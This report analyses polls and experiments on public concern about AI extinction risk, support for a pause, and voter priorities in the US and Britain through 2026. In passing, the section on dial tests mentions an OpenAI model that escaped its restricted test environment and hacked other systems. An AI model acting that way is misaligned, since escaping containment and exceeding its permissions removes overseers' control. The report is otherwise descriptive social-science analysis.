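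This gap probably opened late, because the national figure was still 45% in April 2026, one point below its level three years earlier. If liberals had already become much more concerned by then, moderates would have had to become less concerned to offset them. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans picked robots or AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. That question may understate how much Democrats worried about AI, since 56% of them picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and so had fewer choices left.

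By April 2026, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI to affect society negatively. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The partisan gap may extend beyond AI. In a survey described in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

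The warnings alone don't explain this pattern well, because Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories addressed everyone. If they persuaded many liberals, conservatives either didn't hear them or didn't believe them. Alternatively, liberals may have turned against AI for political reasons, such as distrust of the companies or of the government in office, and become more willing to believe the worst about it. Surveys that measure only how concerned people are can't distinguish these explanations.

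### General unease about AI

Since before the warnings, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew, 2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each year.

| Year | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
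|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

The national figure has risen sharply only once, by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The three warnings came between the same two surveys as ChatGPT's spread and the release of GPT-4, so the series can't separate their effects. The unease persisted until 2026. Chatbots are the more natural explanation for this, because they reached more people every year, while a letter drops out of the news within weeks. This argument is only suggestive, since people who learn of a danger from a letter may well remember it.

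After 2023 the national figure hardly moved. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, despite the resignations from OpenAI in May 2024.

The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among those under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The rise among young adults is more consistent with fear about jobs than with an effect of the warnings. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 61% to 73%, a larger increase than in any other age group.

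### Fear for jobs and expectations of harm

Quinnipiac University's telephone polls of Americans include one AI question that goes back to 2023, about how concerned employed people are that AI may make their own jobs obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll trend tables, 2026). The March 2026 figure comes from 800 workers and has a margin of error of 4.3 points (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The increase since 2025 is therefore probably real, but the increase since 2023 could be due to chance.

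Answers to YouGov's similar question have barely changed. The share of workers concerned that AI will make them lose their job or reduce their hours or pay was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. People seem to worry more about the labour market than about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

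Over the same eleven months, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Part of that rise came from people who previously had no opinion, since their share fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points. In September 2026, when company heads were publicly calling for a slowdown, the share expecting more harm was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed since March. The September poll also found 73% concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but that question was new, and its wording is looser than YouGov's, so it doesn't extend YouGov's series well.

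### Before and after Hinton's resignation

Rethink Priorities polled American adults once before and once after Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. It surveyed 2,444 adults in mid-April 2023, giving both 14 and 21 April as the date, and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Both samples came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies, and the researchers used a statistical model to adjust the answers to the make-up of the adult population.

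Respondents in both polls said how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% in April to 68% in June. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%.

The researchers summarised the change as a probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen June respondent worries more than a randomly chosen April respondent, with ties counting as half. A value of 50% means that the two groups worry equally. The estimate was 52%, with an uncertainty range that included no change and a very slight fall. If worry follows a normal distribution, 52% corresponds to a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations.

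The share of people who worried at least a fair amount rose by 4 points between the two polls. If both were simple random samples, the rough margin of error for that change would be nearly 3 points, so a true rise of more than 7 points would be unlikely. The second poll began three days after the extinction statement, while it was still in the news, so any immediate effect should have been near its strongest.

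The comparison has two limits. Rethink Priorities ran the first poll after the pause letter, so the April figures already included any effect of the letter. This question would also miss a change in opinion if people came to see extinction as a serious possibility without worrying about AI from day to day.

### Support for a pause

In April 2023, a majority of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development regardless of how pollsters worded the question, though the size of the majority varied.

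| Poll, April 2023 | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Only the pause | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, its fears and critics' objections | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, mid-April | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

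In its second poll, YouGov assigned the three wordings at random, making the poll a small survey experiment on the pause letter. Support for a pause was 4 points higher among people told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and what those leaders feared, than among people asked only about a pause. With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 7 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 11. Adding the critics' objections lowered support by 1 point, well within the same margin.

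The same question produced 69% on 3 April and 61% in the second poll, a fall that is probably too large to be due to chance. Interest in the letter may have faded between the polls. YouGov had also changed the questions that came before this one. Respondents in the second poll had just been asked about nuclear weapons and world war, which may have made AI seem less dangerous by comparison.

Rethink Priorities' figure is lower largely because 20% of its respondents chose a neutral option. Of those who took a side, 67% were in favour, compared with 72% for YouGov's bare question. Support did not differ by party and was highest in the oldest age group, whereas in YouGov's second poll people under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about extinction by AI. Fear of extinction can't have been the only reason people wanted a pause, and older people may have been warier of a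 new technology.

### Agreement and disagreement with the extinction statement

The extinction statement also had majority support in Rethink Priorities' June poll, with 59% of respondents agreeing and 26% disagreeing. Many of those who agreed must have thought extinction unlikely. The researchers estimate that half of the public would put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 15% or less, and that the most common answer would be about 1%. These views are compatible, because even a small chance of extinction could justify making it a priority. But the researchers caution that agreement with the statement may not extend to any particular policy.

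Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed 1,101 new respondents and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme. An answer could count under more than one theme. The most common objection, in 36% of answers, was that other problems mattered more, with climate change a frequent example. Younger people raised it more often than older people (43% versus 28%). In 23% of answers, people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them saw other dangers in it, and 22% thought that AI was not a threat yet. One of these respondents wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Smaller groups argued that humans would always control AI (9%) or pointed to its benefits (9%).

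The sample was small and the researchers did not weight it to match the population. They also warn that people may invent reasons for an opinion after forming it. Still, they do not list the signatories' sincerity among their themes, which critics such as Emily Bender had made central to the public argument. A signatory who resigned or gave up shares would answer doubts about sincerity, but would not refute someone who believes that climate change is more urgent or that a computer can always be switched off. A large enough sacrifice might persuade some people who think the danger is far away, because they would not expect anyone to give up a fortune over a problem for the next century.

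### How large a lasting effect the polls allow

YouGov's measure of extinction concern fell by 1 point between April 2023, just after the pause letter, and April 2026. The margin of error was about 4 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 3. That change reflects the combined effect of Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement, the OpenAI departures and everything else that happened in those three years.

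The warnings could have had a larger effect only if something else lowered concern at the same time. The polls give little support to the obvious candidate, which is that AI may seem less dangerous to people who use it every day. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used it. In late 2024, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. Younger people use AI more and were also more worried in 2023, which may account for some of the difference, and comparing users with non-users doesn't show how use changes a person's mind. But if familiarity greatly reduced concern, we wouldn't expect frequent users to be more concerned than non-users.

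The pause letter is harder to assess, because it came before the first reading. If the normal level of concern before the letter was 36%, as it was at the end of 2024, then the letter and GPT-4 together raised concern by about 10 points, and the effect disappeared within 20 months. If 46% was already normal in early 2023, neither had any effect. If concern had been well below 36% before the letter, part of the increase could have lasted. Pew's figures are consistent with this last possibility, since general unease rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and did not fall back. The three warnings could have added at most those 14 points to general unease by the 2023 survey, unless something else was reducing it.

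The polls set a tighter limit on the possible effect of the 2024 resignations. General unease was 2 points lower in 2025 than in 2023. If Pew's samples in those years were about as large as the 3,488 people it surveyed in 2026, the margin of error on that change is around 3 points, so a lasting national rise of about 1 point is still possible. Extinction concern was 7 points lower six months after the resignations than six months before. The people who gave up the most therefore had no visible effect on national opinion, though they may have reached far fewer Americans than the pause letter did.

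These polls cannot rule out a brief effect that faded between two polls, or a small one that lasted. Polls of this size cannot reliably detect a rise of 3 percentage points in concern about extinction, though such a rise would mean roughly eight million more concerned adults in the United States.

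## What experiments find when people are shown a warning

Since 2022 researchers have tested how people react to headlines, news reports, specially written articles, campaign messages and a public talk about AI's dangers. People usually worry more about catastrophe from AI right after seeing or hearing these warnings. The increase was small in the largest experiments, and none of the researchers checked weeks later whether it had lasted.

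### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The two University of Zurich political scientists tested 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

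One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

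The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with the control group, in scale points. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | — | — | +0.31 |
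| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | — | — | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6% or 7% of the scale's width. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the width and was not statistically significant after the correction.

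Most people probably saw the extinction statement in much the same way, as a headline and a few lines of text, but hardly anyone reads five such headlines in a row. The rewriting also put every headline in the same newspaper's voice, so the experiments measure the effect of the message but not any effect of who gave it.

Headlines about extinction also raised belief in AI's capacity for present harm, by about half to two-thirds as much on the five-point scale. A real warning might therefore increase several worries at once, with worry about extinction rising most. YouGov's measures rose almost uniformly in spring 2025, which does not fit that pattern well.

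### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a complaint that became common in 2023. In an editorial, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, describes a Washington Post article from the following week in which critics accused people worried about extinction of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe. People who make this complaint assume that attention is scarce, so fear of a future disaster displaces concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

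If the complaint were true of individuals, people who read the extinction headlines would have cared less about present harms. In the May experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not replicate this result. Judging by the reported P value, the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely.

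The difference between May and June is larger than chance would usually produce. Half the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, whereas the June participants rated all of them. Either of these changes might have affected the results. The paper's title is therefore a slightly stronger claim than its data support, but any distracting effect on individual readers seems small.

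Participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes them as "much more worried" about present risks. That slightly overstates the result, since they rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the paper, points out that someone can think a catastrophe unlikely and still be very worried about it.

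The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who said when the paper was published that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Narayanan distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the groups that lobby governments, and he doesn't think those groups have been distracted either. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they are reluctant to cooperate.

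An experiment on newspaper readers can't show how warnings affect lobbyists, funders and officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

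*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into two premises: that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more hype and investment and a more prominent role for technology executives, and that those effects take attention from present harms. The paper doubts that such talk increases investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. It concedes that executives could distract from present harms if they resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

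Extinction receives a small share of news coverage, which gives little support to the complaint that warnings about it distract from present harms. A case in which a regulator or funder dropped work on a present harm because of these warnings would be stronger evidence, but researchers would need process tracing, not another survey, to find one.

### Tests of real articles and videos

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Each participant read a real news article or watched a real video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears about AI. Before and afterwards, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the probability that AI would do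 so.

The observatory counted someone's awareness as raised if AI entered the list or moved up it. That happened for 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and for 40% on average. The mean estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

These figures probably overstate the change in people's beliefs. People who have just watched a video about AI ending humanity are very likely to think of AI when asked what might end humanity. There was no control group to show how many people change their lists when asked twice. The measure also counts everyone who moved AI up without subtracting anyone who moved it down, so even random changes would appear as increased awareness.

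In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. This time it also had participants rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Awareness raised | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
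| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | — | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video, White House response | about 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |

The Fox News article on Hinton, which reported his remark that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity, had one of the weakest effects. The observatory tested it before he announced that he was leaving Google, when he had sacrificed little by speaking out, so the result can't show whether resigning made him more persuasive.

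The Fox News article doesn't isolate Hinton's influence either. Only 55% of its readers expressed some trust in Fox News, compared with over 80% for The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time. The observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more, but the items also differed in length, format and argument, and 50 people are too few to rank them. The 22-point gap in raised awareness between The Economist and Fox News has a margin of error of about 19 points, and comparing the best and worst of seven items makes a large gap more likely to arise by chance.

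Before seeing any item, 12% of the April 2023 participants listed AI as a likely cause of extinction, up from 7% in December 2022. In 2026 the figure was 34%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which describes its method as rough.

Published articles also had an effect in a more careful study. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One article compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers included answers only from participants who passed a comprehension test.

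The researchers report the results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change in opinion than no change. The evidence was overwhelming that participants came to view AI's effect on society more negatively (a factor of about 147,000) and strong that they became less confident in safety testing (a factor of 37). It was inconclusive on whether they changed their minds about humans losing control of AI, the belief one would most expect such articles to affect, possibly because the researchers used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. Participants' expectations about AI replacing human workers changed little or not at all.

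### Fear, hope and support for a pause

The observatory also asked its April 2023 participants whether AI labs should adopt the six-month pause that the pause letter had called for. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that the share answering yes rose from 24% to 39% after participants saw the news items. Support for a government-imposed pause, if the labs did not act quickly, rose from 22% to 35%.

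The starting figure is far below the majorities pollsters found in the same month, partly because the observatory offered "maybe" as an answer and 37% chose it. Many people seem to have had no settled view, which would make them easier to sway in a survey and perhaps just as easy to sway back.

Support was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items. These explicitly argued for a pause, so participants heard the case for a policy before answering a question about it. In YouGov's randomised comparison, a brief mention of the pause letter had no clear effect. The observatory found a 15-point rise after a longer argument, but it had no control group, so some of the rise may reflect participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

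A reader of the results objected that people on Prolific, the recruitment website, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The observatory replied that small samples are enough to detect large changes. This addresses whether the results could be due to chance, but not whether the participants were unrepresentative.

A master's student at the University of Oxford used a better design to study support for a pause, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risks, and one moved from fear to hope.

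The frightening article raised estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave extinction risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is a little under 4 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause the most. Support was more likely among readers who felt afraid and less likely among those who felt hopeful.

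All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Those readers were also more inclined to think that regulation would work, and people who thought so were more likely to support the agency. Fear may be enough to make people want to stop AI, but they may support a regulator only if they also believe it would work.

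The study used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the texts could explain the differences. Readers also found the frightening article less credible. The student acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely.

A larger American experiment from May 2024 used mock news articles of about 400 words on AI's effects on health care, jobs, public safety and education. Compared with a control group, people who read the negative article supported AI's further development less, by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, but rated federal regulation as more important by only 0.21 points. The pattern was similar in Attari and colleagues' climate experiment, where the researcher's conduct affected credibility much more than policy support.

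### Which messages people would act on

People can agree with a policy in a survey without doing anything about it, so campaigners also want to know what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

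Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample, enough to rank the messages fairly precisely.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so warnings of mass death may not put people off if they can picture the cause.

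The method measures preference between messages, so it can't show that the extinction messages had no effect. They might have persuaded many people and still scored below messages about jobs. Three sentences are also a weak basis for judging a theme. Much of the poor result for mental health came from a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero, the middle of the scale.

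Participants also did not have to sign or write anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme that scored best, might therefore mobilise fewer people than one would expect from its score.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result, including people's tendency to avoid thinking about death and to underestimate exponential growth. They did not examine these explanations in the message test. They work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had an interest in finding a persuasive message. They had no obvious interest in finding that the extinction message did worse than others, since they regard extinction as a real danger themselves.

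Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the order of points in a warning matters. In July and August 2026 the research firm played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The most effective argument for safety rules started with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the recent case of an OpenAI model that escaped its restricted test environment and hacked others, before turning to future catastrophe. A warning that opens with extinction reverses this order. Focus groups are too small, however, to measure how much the order helps.

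### A public talk at Harvard

People who attend a talk hear a much longer warning than people who see a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

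*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from the same 89 people before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could not fall between 50% and 70%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

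People new to the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though two people are too few to show a pattern. If this holds elsewhere, each warning should have less effect than the one before it as the argument becomes familiar.

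Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed with the text of the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 have no matching second survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the true effect was smaller than the measured one. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, so he had a stake in the result, though the fixed questions and anonymous answers left him little room to influence it.

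### From a survey to a national audience

Most of these tests measured how a warning affects people who pay attention to it. The May 2024 experiment with mock news articles excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page. If a news report raised concern by 10 points among those who read it properly, and one adult in ten did so, national concern would rise by 1 point, which ordinary polls can't detect. The experimental results are therefore compatible with flat national polls.

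The effect would shrink further over time. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long its effects lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applied here, the average rise of 6.8 points it found in the estimated probability of extinction would shrink to about 3.4. Showing people one text once also can't capture the repetition that might sustain a real warning's effect, or the public rebuttals that might weaken it.

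The measured effect also depends on how researchers ask about change. In the pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Asking them whether their views changed encourages that answer more than asking the same neutral question before and after the warning.

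Many of the largest increases were reported by people who want to spread the warning, and their studies also tended to lack a control group. It is therefore hard to tell how much their interest affected the results and how much their methods did. Hoes and Gilardi had a control group and no campaign to promote, and they found small effects. But they also used the briefest texts, and reading five headlines should change fewer minds than spending an hour with Soares.

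### Who gives the warning and what it costs

No published experiment appears to have varied how costly a warning about AI was to the person giving it, or to have shown people news of one company's pause and measured their reaction. The effect of a costly warning therefore has to be inferred from studies of AI warnings that weren't costly to give and from research on other subjects, such as the solar panel and climate studies.

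Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment that varied the source of a message about a risk from AI. In it, 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds viewing a mock social media post attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI. Zhang measured how credible participants found the post, how much they feared AI, and whether their trust in AI changed. In the description published with the raw data, Zhang doesn't say which source participants believed most. The sources differed by type of institution or person, so the experiment could not show whether an AI company is more believable when it acts against its own interest.

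Scientists who warn about AI may start at a disadvantage. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science causes unintended consequences. People might view a researcher who resigns over those consequences less negatively, or they might take the resignation as confirmation of their concerns.

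A long list of signatories could help by showing that experts agree. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus made people more willing to raise awareness, but only indirectly, by changing how much agreement people perceived among scientists. The messages also increased hope and support for AI research, so they worked rather differently from a warning.

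The closest evidence on a pause is hypothetical. In an August survey, Just Capital (2026), an American nonprofit that studies how companies behave, asked Americans what problems they would expect if AI development paused. Of those surveyed, 40% said the loss of American technological or military dominance would be a major problem, and 33% said the same of more competition from Chinese AI models. In the same survey, 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Respondents were predicting their reaction to a general slowdown, and they might react differently if one company stopped while its competitors carried on.

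## Whether worry about AI became a priority for voters

Many Americans who worry about AI still rank it far below prices, immigration and the quality of their government. More than a quarter of voters think AI is likely to end humanity, but hardly any of them treat AI as a leading issue. In the November 2026 congressional elections, many voters acted on one AI issue, data centres, which the 2023 warnings were not about.

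### Why legislators respond to salience

A legislator who wants to win re-election has to consider how many voters would change their vote over an issue, as well as how many agree with a policy. Suppose that 200,000 of a district's 300,000 voters want stricter rules for AI, but only 2% of them would change their vote over the issue. Ignoring them risks 4,000 votes. If 30,000 voters want lower fuel taxes and half of them would change their vote over it, ignoring them risks 15,000. The smaller group has more influence, even if most of the district disagrees with it.

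The large majority in this example is realistic. In June and July 2026, 68% of American adults said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them would change their vote over the issue. If few would, a legislator would have little to fear at the next election from doing nothing, but might still act for other reasons, such as pressure from organised activists.

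### Belief in extinction without priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the online magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues.

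That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, 5% to 6% ranked AI that high, and rounding in the published figures could explain the difference. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to make people hardly any more likely to treat it as a political priority.

Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. The poll also found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the industries already most exposed to AI. This fits Jain and Yank-Jacobs's explanation, though voters might also rank AI low because they think extinction is far off or that politicians can't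 prevent it. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because voters can still care about an issue they rank third or fourth.

### Issue rankings before and after the warnings

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. It has no separate category for answers about AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology". The figures below come from Gallup (2023), Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) and Gallup (2026).

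| Date of poll | Timing | Named technology | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Before the pause letter | None | Government, 14% |
| April 2023 | Just after the pause letter | Less than 0.5% | Government, 18% |
| June 2024 | Month after the OpenAI resignations | None | Immigration, 22% |
| July 2026 | Before the September slowdown calls | Less than 0.5% | Government, 28% |

In April 2023, less than 0.5% of the 1,013 people Gallup interviewed, or at most five people, gave an answer in this category. In June 2024, none of 1,005 did. The share never exceeded 1% in the monthly polls from December 2023 to May 2024 or from January to July 2026.

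Gallup may have counted some answers about AI under other headings, such as unemployment, but only 1% to 3% of people named unemployment in the first seven months of 2026. The question also cannot detect small changes. If a warning doubled the share of people who considered AI the country's main problem from 0.2% to 0.4%, the published figure would stay the same. The series does show that the warnings did not make AI a leading national concern in the months it covers.

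Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lets survey respondents choose as many important issues as they like, so AI could appear in the results without displacing the cost of living. In June 2026, 88% of adults in Great Britain chose the cost of living, 78% the National Health Service and 70% the economy (ONS, 2026). The bulletin lists five other common choices, from crime (61%) to housing (52%), but not AI. The cost of living and the health service have been the top two issues since October 2022, before any of the three warnings of 2023.

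The share of British adults who thought AI brought more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The first two readings came before and after the OpenAI resignations, so the resignations had no visible effect on this measure. The later rise did not make AI one of the country's most commonly chosen issues.

AI may affect British voters' priorities indirectly, through fear for jobs. The share who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% two years later, and nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. However, the survey didn't ask why employment mattered, and a job shortage unrelated to AI could have produced the same rise.

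### Which AI problems concern voters most

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. It asked about some areas in February and March 2026 and others in June and July, with about 1,300 respondents each time.

| Area | Expected a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% |
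| Children's safety online | 61% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 51% |
| Environmental protection | 48% |
| Mental health | 48% |
| Household utility costs | 38% |

The Annenberg survey did not include human extinction or losing control of AI, so it can't show where those would rank. People may also expect one effect to be negative but worry more about another. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improved, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. Annenberg's respondents were less sure about utility costs than about jobs, with 26% giving no opinion on utility costs. People may therefore be more confident that AI will destroy jobs but more bothered that their own bills could rise.

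Politico's respondents were also less likely to support a new data centre in their area when the question mentioned higher energy bills. Support fell from 37% to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. By contrast, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was about the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), after falling to 31% in 2025.

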